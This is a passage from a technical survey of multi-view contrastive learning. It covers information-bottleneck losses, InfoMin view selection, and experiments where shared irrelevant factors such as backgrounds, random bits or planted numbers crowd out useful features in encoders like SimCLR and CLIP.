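The four noise bits in v1 worsen the longer bound without hurting the best classifier, which can ignore them. They would hurt a classifier trained on a few labelled examples, but the Bayes error is the lowest error achievable with unlimited data and computation.

If v1 determines the target T and ε is 0.02 nats, the best classifier on z1 is wrong at most 2% of the time. Sridharan and Kakade's bound gives 10%. Their bound is the better choice when v1 leaves much uncertainty about T, because it limits only the error beyond that of the best classifier on v1.

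### Why some assumption about the task is unavoidable

Without an assumption such as redundancy, any encoder that discards information about a discrete input is useless for predicting some label. Federici and colleagues prove this by constructing a label y that is independent of the representation z1 but, together with z1, determines the input. For the representation (C,B) in the photograph example, y is the tag and the noise, (U,N1). The label can also be artificial. Suppose an input takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often and the encoder merges 2 and 3. Then y can be heads for 2, tails for 3, and the result of a fair coin flip for 1.

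The construction works for deterministic encoders but can fail for noisy ones. An encoder that outputs a uniformly random bit with a 10% chance of flipping it discards 0.47 bits of information. Any label that depends on the bit is still partly predictable from the output, because the difference in the label's probability between the two values is 80% as large for the output as for the original bit. The label in the theorem would be the error itself, which is a property of the encoder, not of the data. The weaker conclusion still holds for every encoder, because any lost information hurts performance when the task is to recover the input exactly.

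### Two losses that remove unshared information

Federici and colleagues add the penalty on extra information that InfoNCE lacks, in a method they call the multi-view information bottleneck. For each view, they want to minimise

I(z1;v1|v2) − λ I(z1;v2)

Neither part is easy to calculate. They replace I(z1;v2) with I(z1;z2), which cannot be larger, and estimate that from samples. For the other part, their encoders output a probability distribution for each input, usually described by a mean and a variance per dimension. The exact value of I(z1;v1|v2) compares p(z1|v1) with p(z1|v2), and the latter is unknown. Substituting the second encoder's distribution, p(z2|v2), gives an upper limit:

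I(z1;v1|v2) ≤ average of D( p(z1|v1) ‖ p(z2|v2) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging over both directions and rescaling gives the training loss:

−I(z1;z2) + β × (average divergence between the two encoders)

If both distributions are Gaussian with means μ1 and μ2 and the same fixed variance σ², the divergence is ‖μ1 − μ2‖²/(2σ²), so the penalty pulls paired representations together. With deterministic encoders, the penalty on the noisy bit would be infinite, because their outputs would disagree in 10% of pairs. The method therefore needs noisy encoders to balance the two goals. β starts very small and increases gradually during training, because a large initial value makes the encoder collapse.

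Tsai and colleagues use deterministic encoders, for which I(z1;v1|v2) equals H(z1|v2). This suggests training v2 to predict z1, the reverse of the usual direction. Their composite loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

- a contrastive loss, which raises I(z1;z2);
- a forward prediction loss, which rewards reconstructing v2 from z1;
- an inverse prediction loss, the squared distance ‖z1 − z2‖², which lowers H(z1|v2).

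On its own, the inverse loss would reward a constant output. Results were sensitive to its weight, and the best setting made the inverse loss about a tenth as large as the contrastive or forward loss. The method by Wang and colleagues also adds a reward for pairs with high cosine similarity. All three derivations thus give alignment more weight relative to spread than InfoNCE does.

Extending these methods to more than two views is harder than adding up pairs. In an example from Federici and colleagues, the views v1, v2 and v3 are independent fair bits and T = v1 XOR v3. Then v1 and v2 are redundant for T, and so are v2 and v3, but v1 and v3 are not. *RePercENT* (Rizou, Frossard and Thanou, 2026) divides each view into shared and private parts separately for every other view, so the number of parts grows quadratically with the number of views rather than exponentially. It keeps the divergence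 penalty and proves that the ideal decomposition is among the optima of its joint objective if Minimum Necessary Information is attainable and the shared part has enough weight. If Minimum Necessary Information is unattainable, the best value of the objective falls short of the ideal by at most a fixed amount. *OVA-IB* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares each view with all the others at once. Its encoder for one view should keep what the rest can jointly predict, which can include relationships that no single pair reveals.

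### Tests on sketches, tags and handwriting

Federici and colleagues tested their method on Sketchy, which has 75,471 hand-drawn sketches and 12,500 photographs in 125 classes. They added 60,502 photographs from ImageNet and trained one encoder for photographs and another for sketches. Given a new sketch, the system had to rank all 73,002 photographs so that those of the same class came first. It reached a mean average precision of 0.856, where 1 is a perfect ranking, against 0.810 for the best earlier method. Of its top 200 results, 84.8% were correct, slightly fewer than the 86.6% of another earlier method. Without the divergence penalty, mean average precision was 0.008, which is chance for 125 classes, because the two encoders no longer had to place matching content at the same point and the distance between their outputs was a poor measure of whether a sketch and a photograph matched.

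Class labels determined the training pairs. Each pair combined a random photograph with a random sketch of the same class, so the views were independent given the class. They shared at most log₂ 125, or about 7, bits of information, all of it about the class. Redundancy held by construction, and there was no irrelevant shared information to retain. The result shows that the loss can extract a class when the views share nothing else, but not that it can find a target among other shared factors.

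The experiment on MIR-Flickr paired photographs with their user tags, without using labels. One view was a list of 3,857 image features, and the other recorded which of the 2,000 most frequent tags a photograph had. The encoder was trained on 749,647 pairs, and a classifier then learned to predict 38 topics from up to 10,000 labelled photographs. Compared with no penalty, β = 1 greatly improved accuracy when labels were scarce but slightly reduced it when all the labels were available. The best value of β on validation data was 0.001. Federici and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at β = 1 to violations of redundancy. For instance, one photograph has the topics clouds, sky and structures, but its tags are about colours, a commercial centre and a building. An encoder that keeps only the information shared with the tags need not record the clouds.

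For MNIST, the views were two randomly distorted copies of the same handwritten digit, with 20% of the pixels corrupted. No labels were involved in the pairing. The team then estimated how much each representation retained and trained a linear classifier with one labelled example per digit or with all 60,000:

| Method | Information about the image (nats) | Information about the digit (nats) | Accuracy, 10 labels | Accuracy, 60,000 labels |
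|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view bottleneck, β = 1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| Same objective without the penalty | 11.1 | 2.3 | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| Single-view infomax | 13.7 | 2.2 | 35.0% | 78.2% |
| Variational autoencoder, strong compression | 3.0 | 1.0 | 43.8% | 87.2% |

The variational autoencoder learns to reconstruct an image from a compressed code, without a second view to determine which information to keep. It kept about as much information as the multi-view bottleneck, but less than half as much about the digit. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 2.3 nats, so the multi-view bottleneck kept little besides the digit. The bottleneck's representations formed ten compact clusters, and one labelled example per cluster was enough to identify its digit.

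The retention bound does not explain this success. Two distorted copies of one handwritten digit also share much of its stroke thickness and style, so they almost certainly share far more than 2.4 nats. The encoder was therefore not sufficient for the second view, and the missing information, I(v1;v2|z1), could be large enough that the bound guarantees nothing. The penalty is a likelier explanation. Digit identity survives the distortions intact, but thickness and slant survive only in part, like the noisy bit. An encoder penalized for unshared information would keep the digit first, much as the encoder in Wang and colleagues' synthetic test kept the clean dimensions. When corruption approached 100% of the pixels, the second view no longer showed the digit and accuracy deteriorated.

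Tsai and colleagues tested their composite loss on Omniglot, which contains twenty drawings of each handwritten character, each by a different person. They trained on 964 characters and tested on 659 others. The system had five labelled drawings of each test character as references and assigned each remaining drawing to the character of its nearest reference. Random guessing would be correct 0.15% of the time. Combining contrastive and predictive losses gave better accuracy than either alone and reduced overfitting. Adding the inverse loss to the contrastive one also helped on photographs and captions from MS COCO, where redundancy is less plausible.

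As in Sketchy, the Omniglot pairs depended on labels, since the second view was a different drawing of the same character, slightly rotated or shifted. The two drawings shared almost nothing besides the character, so I(v1;v2|T) was close to zero. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that using labels makes a direct comparison with ordinary methods unfair. They also trained with two distortions of a single drawing, as SimCLR does. Those pairs share the writer's style as well as the character, and the encoder trained on them was much less accurate on new characters.

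## Choosing what the two views share, from 2020

On Omniglot, two drawings of a character by different people made better training pairs than two distortions of one drawing, because they did not share a writer's style. The choice of views therefore determines much of what the encoder keeps. Tian and colleagues turned this into the InfoMin principle, which is that the two views should share as little information as possible, as long as each still contains all the information in the original about the target.

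### The best views for a known task

Let x be the original photograph. InfoMin chooses v1 and v2 to minimise

I(v1;v2), subject to I(v1;T) = I(v2;T) = I(x;T)

According to the paper's main proposition, contrastive training on these views gives the optimal representation for T if both encoders are minimal sufficient.

The proof is short. Under the constraint, v1 already holds all the target information in x, so v2 can add none and I(v2;T|v1) = 0. Expanding I(v2;v1,T) in both possible orders gives

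I(v1;v2) = I(x;T) + I(v1;v2|T)

Only the shared information that is irrelevant to the target remains to be minimised. When it reaches zero, the views are independent given the target, as Blum and Mitchell assumed, and also redundant. InfoMin makes these two properties goals in designing the views, whereas earlier work relied on the data having them.

The information the views share beyond I(x;T) cannot always be reduced to zero. If x is a fair bit and T is a copy of x that is flipped 10% of the time, each view has to determine x, so the views share 1 bit although I(x;T) is 0.53 bits. The conclusion about the representation still holds, because the optimal representation for this T is also the whole bit.

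In the photograph example, x holds 3 bits about the target, which consists of the class and the tag. The original crops break the constraint because the second one lacks the tag. A better pair would show the tag in both crops but have unrelated backgrounds. These crops would share exactly 3 bits, and a minimal sufficient encoder would output the class and the tag.

Tian and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Views that share less than I(x;T) lack information the task needs. Views that share exactly the target information are at the sweet spot. Views that share more also contain irrelevant information, which can make a classifier generalise worse. However, the amount of shared information alone does not identify the regime. The original crops share 5 bits, which counts as excess, but those bits do not include the tag. Two crops with only the background in common would share 3 bits, the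 right amount, but would be useless for the task.

The assumption about encoders also matters. Ordinary contrastive training can leave information in the representation beyond what the views share, so a real encoder may still be useful when the views share too little information about the task (the missing-information regime).

### Patches, colours and crops

If views lose irrelevant information first, accuracy should rise and then fall as they share less. Tian and Sun (2020), in *Understanding View Selection for Contrastive Learning*, illustrate this with patches from a photograph of a panda. Some pairs of patches can be matched by colour and texture alone, and others share too little to be matched at all. Between these extremes, patches that show different parts of the panda share the animal itself.

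In the experiment with 64-pixel patches, Tian and colleagues placed the second patch between 64 and 384 pixels to the right of the first and the same distance down. They used very large photographs so that distant patches would not always lie near the edges. The InfoNCE estimate of shared information fell as the distance grew, but accuracy on both test collections peaked at 128 pixels.

They also split images by colour, with one channel as the first view and the other two as the second. Red, green and blue channels are strongly correlated. Other colour spaces, such as YDbDr, separate brightness from colour and leave the views with less in common. Accuracy at recognising objects and at labelling regions of indoor scenes improved steadily as the estimated mutual information between the views fell. Accuracy did not decline at the lowest estimates, so this experiment shows only half of the predicted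 curve.

In ImageNet experiments that varied one distortion at a time, accuracy was highest when the minimum random crop size was 20% of the image. The 8% minimum common in supervised training gave accuracy more than a percentage point lower in one set-up. For colour changes, the best strength in a range from 0.125 to 2.5 was near 1.0, the value SimCLR already used.

Combining several strong distortions gave 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear readout of a ResNet-50, a network with about 24 million weights. This was a record in 2020, nearly four points above SimCLR. Better views explain only part of this result. After 100 epochs of training, adding shuffled image pieces raised accuracy from 63.6% to 65.9%, and a two-layer projection head raised it further to 67.3%. Most of the remaining gain came from training for 800 epochs.

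Much larger models have since surpassed this result. Among the models compared in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, DINOv3 has the best ImageNet score, 89.0%. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.7 billion images. A 300-million-parameter model trained with the older DINOv2 method on the standard ImageNet images reaches 83.8%. Both scores come from a classifier that learns how to weight the image patches, which is more flexible than a linear readout.

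### Learning the views

Tian and colleagues then trained a generator to find a better colour space. It applied the same invertible function to every pixel and split the three resulting channels into two views. Two encoders tried to raise the InfoNCE estimate between the views, and the generator tried to lower it. A semi-supervised version also required a classifier on each view to predict the object, using 5,000 labelled images. The team then froze the generator, trained new encoders on its views without labels, and measured accuracy on STL-10:

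| How the colour space was obtained | Starting from RGB | Starting from YDbDr |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 81.5% | 86.6% |
| Lower the estimate, no labels | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| Keep the label information only | 79.9% | 78.5% |
| Both goals | 86.0% | 87.0% |

Both goals in the principle contribute, since neither alone came close to the two combined. Without labels, the generator usually removed too much, and its RGB result varied by 3.2 points between runs. But the practical gain is small. The colour space learned from RGB did slightly worse than plain YDbDr, which people had designed long before, and learning improved YDbDr by only 0.4 points.

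The labels also weaken the case for using such views in general-purpose training, where the target task is unknown. Meeting InfoMin's constraint requires either labels or prior knowledge of what the task will need.

### Equal estimates, unequal accuracy

The curves plot accuracy against an estimate of mutual information. This estimate cannot exceed log K, which is about 16 bits in the ImageNet runs, where 65,536 negatives were used. It also depends on the network, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, so they changed only the views within each plot. Even then, the estimate can fall because a pair has become harder for that network to match. For example, inverting the colours of one view leaves the mutual information unchanged but might lower the estimate.

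An experiment in the paper's appendix shows more directly that the amount of information two views share is not enough to predict accuracy. One view was a blurred image, and the other was the detail that the blur removed. The estimate of shared information was highest at a blur setting of 0.7. As the blur increased from there, the estimate fell, while accuracy rose to a peak at 1.0 and then fell. As the blur decreased from 0.7, both the estimate and accuracy fell. Two pairs of views can therefore have the same estimate but different accuracy, because they share different information.

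A sweet spot can also be explained without mutual information. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Wen and Wang, 2025) bounds the loss of a simple classifier by the contrastive loss, a correction for negatives of the same class, and two distances between representations. The first is the smallest distance between distorted versions of two different images from the same class. The second is the largest distance between two distorted versions of the same image. Stronger distortion tends to reduce the first, through the overlap between images described earlier, and to increase the second, so the best strength balances the two. Since both theories predict an inverted U, finding one is weak evidence for InfoMin in particular.

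The principle also assumes a single target, but in Tian and colleagues' own experiments on synthetic videos (Colorful Moving-MNIST), the best views changed with the task. *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) goes further and questions whether each view must keep the label information at all. It points out that SimCLR's colour changes disturb information needed to identify birds. If the aim were complete invariance to colour, engineers could convert every image to greyscale, but they usually don't.

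The experiments used a viewmaker, a network that learns to add limited disturbances that make matching views as hard as possible. The training images were CIFAR-10 photographs with digits, shapes or letters drawn on top, and the two tasks were recognising the photographed object and recognising the overlay. Although the viewmaker often made the overlay unreadable, the encoder trained with it recognised 94.3% of the digits and 69.3% of the objects in the digit images, compared with 86.7% and 58.8% for standard distortions. It also did better with shapes, but with letters it recognised fewer objects, 71.9% compared with 74.8%.

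Tamkin and colleagues conclude that a distortion can work by sometimes hiding an easy feature, so that the encoder has to learn others. InfoMin cannot account for this effect because it assumes sufficient encoders, which record everything the views share. For real encoders, a view that occasionally loses label information can be better than one that never does.

### A nuisance disappears only if it varies

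Augmentation creates views by distorting images at random, and the choice of distortions specifies what is irrelevant. In the photograph example, replacing the background separately in each crop removes its 3 bits from the shared information, but pasting the same new background into both crops does not reduce what they share.

The result is less clear when the background varies only partly between views. If each background bit flips in 10% of second crops, it behaves like the earlier noisy bit, and an exactly minimal sufficient encoder would still keep the whole background. An encoder with limited capacity might drop the background to keep information that varies less. The amount of variation needed to remove the background then depends on what other information the encoder could keep instead.

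In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) answer this exactly for linear encoders. In their model, each image has k directions of useful signal, and Gaussian noise affects all the others. The noise is part of the stored image, so both views inherit it. Augmentation adds ordinary random variation, plus fresh noise of the same kind at α times the original strength. The encoder has only k outputs, so it succeeds if it uses all of them for signal.

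A joint-embedding encoder whose k outputs must stay varied and uncorrelated keeps the k directions in which the two views correlate most. In a direction where the image has variance s and augmentation adds variance a to each view, the correlation is s/(s + a). For Gaussian data, a higher correlation means more mutual information, so these are also the directions with the most shared information.

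Suppose one signal direction has s = 1 and a = 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.8. In a noise direction that only the fresh noise affects, the correlation is 1/(1 + α²), so the encoder picks the signal only if α is above 0.5. With no fresh noise, the noise is perfectly correlated between views, so the encoder picks it.

More data does not remove this requirement. In supervised learning, many images with different noise have the same label, so a linear model learns to ignore the noise given enough examples. In paired training, the noise helps to match the views however large the dataset is.

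Van Assel and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by giving every image a fixed corruption, such as fog, and then adding more of the same corruption separately to each view. With SimCLR, the added corruption helped in 67.5% of cases across 16 corruptions at five strengths. For one level of fog, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 67.1%. Adding a mild corruption often helped even when the original was severe, so the two strengths do not have to match precisely. The method did not help against spatter, perhaps because spatter covers useful parts of the image, whereas in the theory signal and noise lie in separate directions.

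### Real noise in cell images

The fog experiments had the advantage that the researchers knew the corruption. Patil and Wang (2026), in *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, worked with 32,266 fluorescence images of single cells, in which noise varies with brightness in an unknown way. Their method, SEANA, first learns a brightness scale on which the noise is about equally strong everywhere. It then removes noise with a standard denoiser, adds fresh noise separately to each view, and converts the result back to the original scale. A linear readout had to identify seven stages of the cell cycle:

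| Training images | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.9% | 63.4% |
| Denoised on the learned scale, no fresh noise | 47.3% | 59.6% |
| Denoised with fresh noise, ordinary scale | 74.2% | 46.5% |
| Denoised with fresh noise, learned scale | 75.5% | 75.7% |

Denoising alone barely improved SimCLR, likely in part because any remaining noise is still the same in both views. Fresh noise produced nearly all of SimCLR's gain, even on the ordinary scale, where it matched the real noise poorly. This fits a theory in which the match only has to exceed a minimum.

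BYOL, which uses no negatives, did worse with poorly matched noise than with no noise, and its representations collapsed almost onto a line. The linear theory cannot explain this failure because it requires the outputs to vary, which rules out collapse.

Patil and Wang also measured the effect on the encoder directly. They added noise to each CIFAR-10 test image eight times, with the same strength but a new random pattern each time, and calculated how much of the variation in the representations came from the noise. Under strong Gaussian noise, SEANA lowered this share from 11.5% to 6.3% on average, so some of the noise still affected the representations. The method also assumes that noise is independent from pixel to pixel, which isn't true of radar images, for example.

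Large current models still depend on variation between views. In *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, removing the independent colour and brightness changes lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the JEM method from 82.8% to 74.8%. Removing the masks that hide parts of the image lowered it by only half a point. The team suspects that without colour changes, the model matches pixel-level details instead of learning what the patches show.

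### Predicting representations or pixels

Reconstruction methods train an encoder and a decoder to restore an image from a distorted version. The best known, the masked autoencoder (MAE), hides patches of an image and predicts their pixels. These methods do not require two representations to agree, so they might seem less exposed to shared nuisances.

Van Assel and colleagues found that this depends on the strength of the noise. A linear reconstruction encoder keeps the directions that reduce the squared error most, and the reduction is s²/(s + a). Large variations therefore have priority, even if they are noise. With the same signal as before, the minimum amounts of fresh noise are:

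| Noise variance in the image | Joint embedding needs α above | Reconstruction needs α above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no minimum |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 11.1 |

Reconstruction is safer when the noise is weak, because restoring the noise reduces the decoder's error only slightly. When the noise is strong, joint embedding depends much less on augmentation than reconstruction does.

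Experiments with deep networks mostly agree. When Van Assel and colleagues raised three kinds of corruption from the mildest to the most severe level, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% of its starting value for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. They used linear readouts, which tend to underrate MAE. With the more flexible classifier in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, MAE still trails JEM on ImageNet, at 78.4% against 82.8%, with the same images and a model of the same size.

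The ranking reverses when nearly everything in the image matters. In *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging*, Kazimi and Sandfeld (2026) trained five methods on simulated electron diffraction patterns and then fine-tuned them to estimate a crystal's orientation. Mirroring a pattern can change the orientation it represents, so standard flips train an encoder to ignore differences it needs for this task. Replacing the flips with changes that a real microscope could produce reduced DINOv2's average error from 9.85 to 5.60 degrees. MAE's error was below 2 degrees with either set of augmentations, far lower than that of any joint-embedding method.

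Joint embedding is also more sensitive than pixel prediction to how an image is masked. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studied networks that predict the representation of hidden regions from the visible ones. On ImageNet-100, hiding solid blocks gave 64.3% accuracy, while hiding scattered patches gave 40.8%. Strips as large and continuous as the blocks gave only 40.3%. Xie and Alanwar explain that a network can fill in a strip using simple cues from nearby pixels, but needs knowledge of the larger scene to fill in the middle of a block. The choice of mask changed accuracy by up to 25 points for networks that predicted representations, but by only 7 for networks that predicted pixels.

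### Designing views with expert knowledge

Medical images offer a direct test of InfoMin, because doctors often know where the relevant information is. Glaucoma mainly shows in the optic disc, a small region of the retina. DINO's usual random crops often miss it, so many pairs of crops share no relevant information.

Guided by InfoMin, Meena and Seelamantula (2026) redesigned DINO's crops in *Augmentation Strategy for DINO in Glaucoma Classification*. The teacher network received close crops of the optic disc with the blood vessels removed, and the student received crops at three scales, all containing the disc. They scored a linear readout by the probability that it ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. Averaged over seven datasets, the score rose from 0.788 to 0.818 with about 1,200 labelled images and from 0.780 to 0.836 with about 78,000.

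The results support InfoMin's case for keeping task-relevant shared information better than its case for removing the rest. Keeping the vessels in the teacher's crops, which adds mostly irrelevant shared information, lowered the two scores only to 0.812 and 0.831. Swapping the teacher's and student's crops lowered them to 0.741 and 0.749, worse than the default. Mutual information is symmetric, so the two arrangements are equivalent under InfoMin, even though it matters which network sees which view in methods with a separate teacher.

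The design also required one model to find the disc and another to find the vessels. Kazimi and Sandfeld propose a simpler test for scientific images, which accepts a distortion only if it reflects a symmetry of the measurement or a real variation in the instrument. Choosing distortions this way raised DINOv2's accuracy on real microscope images from 66.7% to 76.7% after fine-tuning, but SimCLR's stayed near 89%. With frozen encoders, no method gained more than 1.5 points, so part of the benefit appears only with fine-tuning.

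In some simplified models, the choice of views completely determines the learned representation. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) starts from a desired representation and derives the augmentation that would produce it. This requires already knowing the representation, much as InfoMin requires knowing the target.

Engineers have less control over what the views share when the views come with the data, as photographs and captions do. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) warns that guarantees for designed augmentations do not carry over to such pairs. The conditions behind those guarantees become hypotheses about the data, which researchers have to justify case by case.

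## Experiments in which shared but irrelevant factors crowd out the rest, from 2020

When views share an irrelevant factor, the encoder may keep it alongside the useful shared factors or in place of one of them.

In the photograph example, the two crops share the class C (2 bits) and the background B (3 bits). If the representation keeps both, the background does little harm when labels are plentiful, because a classifier can learn to ignore it. If the representation keeps only B, the background has displaced the class, and no classifier can recover the class from B, however many labels it is trained on.

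The theory of sufficient representations predicts that an encoder will keep irrelevant shared factors, but not that these will displace the class. A sufficient encoder cannot drop the class, because the views share it. Encoder B is not sufficient, and for such encoders the retention bound also subtracts the missing shared information. The first crop holds 3 bits about the target. Subtracting 1 bit for the tag and 2 bits for the missing class leaves zero, so the bound does not guarantee that B retains any information about the target. The bound therefore allows displacement but does not predict when it will happen.

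To test whether an irrelevant factor displaces a useful one, researchers can train one encoder on views that share only the useful factor and another on views that share both. If there is no displacement, a linear readout should predict the useful factor about equally well from either encoder. Much lower accuracy with the second encoder suggests displacement, although that encoder may still retain the information in a form that a linear readout can't recover.

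### A digit drifting over a photograph

Tian and colleagues made this comparison with their synthetic videos, Colorful Moving-MNIST. Each video shows a handwritten digit drifting across a small canvas and bouncing off its edges, in front of a fixed photograph. The first view is the first ten frames. The second is a single image based on frame 20, in which the team kept some of three factors (the digit, its position and the background) and replaced the others at random. They trained with batches of 128 and used a linear readout for each of three tasks:

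| Factors the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Background and digit | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| Background and position | 88.8% | 53.8% | 15.9 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| None (network trained on labels) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

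When the views shared only the digit, the encoder got 16.8% of digits wrong. When they shared the digit and the other two factors, it got 88.8% wrong, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

Whenever the views shared the background, it displaced the digit and the position, while its own error rose by less than five points. The digit also displaced the position when the views shared only those two factors. The position error was then 13.7 pixels, compared with 3.95 when the views shared position alone.

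The encoder trained on position alone kept some information that its views did not share. Its digit classification error was 57.9%, well below what guessing would give, perhaps because locating a digit involves detecting its strokes. It recognised digits far better than the encoder trained on background and digit, even though that encoder's views shared the digit.

Tian and colleagues suggest that the background crowds out the other factors because it has the most bits. Picking the matching view from a batch of 128 takes at most 7 bits, and a background photograph can supply them all. The number of bits is a weaker explanation for why the digit displaced its position. If the digits in the two views matched only in class and position, about 13 of the 128 candidates would have the right class, and position could have separated most of them. The encoder had only 64 outputs, so limited capacity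 may also have contributed.

### Large digits, small digits and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied the effect in larger networks and called it feature suppression. They pasted a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph in nine fixed places, then trained SimCLR on these images. They varied the number of distinct digit images in the training set to control how much information the digits supplied, since m distinct images supply at most log₂ m bits.

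As the number of different digits rose, a linear readout classified the digits more accurately and the objects in the photographs much less accurately. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely affected this trade-off. A network of the same type trained with object labels was about equally accurate regardless of the number of different digits, so the digits did not hide the objects.

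In another experiment, each image contained two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The team then tested how well a linear readout could name a digit of the smaller size:

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | Trained with labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
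| 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 40 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 74.5% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. Having several objects in an image did not cause the problem. With digits of equal size placed at random, SimCLR reached 98.9% accuracy when the training images contained either one or eight digits, and 96.4% when they contained sixteen.

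Both digits come from the same collection, so their classes carry the same number of bits. The small digit also stayed the same as the other digit got larger. The amount of information therefore cannot explain why the large digit displaced the small one. A more likely explanation is how easily the network can detect each digit. A lower temperature delayed the displacement but did not prevent it.

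In the third experiment, Chen, Luo and Li controlled the exact number of irrelevant bits. They added n channels to the red, green and blue channels of each image. Each added channel was filled entirely with zeros or entirely with ones, and together they encoded a random n-bit number. SimCLR's distortions did not change these channels, so both views of an image carried the same number, which was unrelated to the picture.

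On MNIST, accuracy fell quickly with the first few added bits, and a few more made the representation useless for recognising digits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 added bits were enough to make the network ignore the colour channels completely. Results on ImageNet were similar. These counts slightly overstate the information added, because two images can receive the same number by chance.

The team tried several ways of avoiding the effect:

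| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Different batch sizes | Accuracy still collapsed |
| A memory of past examples as extra negatives | Accuracy still collapsed |
| Other losses that reward alignment and spread | Accuracy still collapsed |
| Lower temperature, or more weight on spread | Slightly better, but worse when there were no added bits |
| BYOL, which has no negatives | Also affected, in preliminary tests |
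| A variational autoencoder of the same size | Much less affected |

The variational autoencoder has to reconstruct every channel, so it would have a large error if it ignored the picture. A contrastive network can ignore the picture when the random number is enough to identify the partner.

Under the InfoNCE formula, once the encoder has recorded the random number, also recording the picture lowers the loss by less as the number of random bits grows. With 1,024 independent candidates, the picture can lower the loss by up to 10 bits when there are no random bits, by about 5.0 bits when there are 5, by 0.83 when there are 10 and by only 0.03 when there are 15. Each added random bit doubles the number of candidates needed for the same reduction, so restoring the 0.83-bit reduction with 15 random bits would take about 32,768 candidates.

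Chen, Luo and Li found the same pattern when they trained a network only to spread out its representations of random bits. The loss stopped improving after a few bits, and they estimated that 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion examples. This saturation explains the end of the accuracy curve better than its beginning. Accuracy had already dropped after the first few random bits, when encoding the picture could still have lowered the loss substantially.

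Colour plays a similar role in ordinary photographs. SimCLR learns much less about objects when it is trained without random colour changes, which Chen, Luo and Li interpret as colour suppressing object class. Engineers can fix this problem because they know how to change colours without changing the object, but they may not have a suitable distortion for every factor that is easy to learn.

### Numbers planted in images and captions

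Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, applied the idea to pairs of images and captions. They assigned each image a six-digit number, drew it in handwritten digits across the top, and added it to the end of each of the image's captions. This left the original content in place but made every pair easy to match.

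They trained two models with InfoNCE on Flickr30k and MS-COCO, which both have five captions per image. CLIP had already been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and they trained it for five more epochs. They trained the image and caption encoders of VSE++, a smaller model, for 30 epochs.

The test was to find the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score adds up six percentages: how often a correct match is among the top one, five or ten results, in each direction. The maximum is 600. When the test data also contained the planted numbers, both models scored perfectly. Without them, the scores were as follows:

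| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and latent target decoding | With numbers and implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ did no better than a random ranking. CLIP scored lower than it had before the extra training, so the planted numbers had made it worse at using features it had already learned.

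A control makes it unlikely that the numbers simply obscured the content. When Bleeker and colleagues put the numbers only in the images or only in the captions, CLIP's scores did not drop, and VSE++ lost a little in one of the two set-ups. Apart from that small loss, the numbers lowered scores only when both views contained them. The team also drew each number from a range of 2ⁿ values. Scores fell further as n grew, and a constant number, which carries no information, did not affect CLIP.

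This test is stricter than a linear readout. Retrieval compares the two representations directly, so a representation could still contain a description of the scene, but with too little weight to affect the ranking. A classifier trained on the representation might have recovered some of that information. The results show that the content no longer affects matching, which is a slightly weaker finding than that the encoder has discarded it.

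The last two columns of the table show attempted fixes. Latent target decoding trains an extra network to reproduce, from the caption's representation, the vector that a separate pretrained sentence encoder assigns to the caption. This penalises a caption encoder that records only the number, and it helped both models. Implicit feature modification makes the matching task harder by lowering the score of the true pair and raising the scores of the negatives by a fixed amount. It helped CLIP more than latent target decoding did but did not help VSE++. Neither method restored either model's original performance.

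### A theorem about several captions per image

Bleeker and colleagues also proved a theorem about images with more than one caption. In one of their examples, both captions mention boats and a car, but only caption A mentions that the car is red and only caption B mentions that it is on a street. Let S be the information that the image shares with both captions, CA what it shares only with A, and CB what it shares only with B. The ideal image representation for this task contains

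S + CA + CB

A minimal sufficient representation for caption B contains only S + CB, so it doesn't include the car's colour. By the theorem, contrastive training never produces the ideal representation if at least one caption has unique information.

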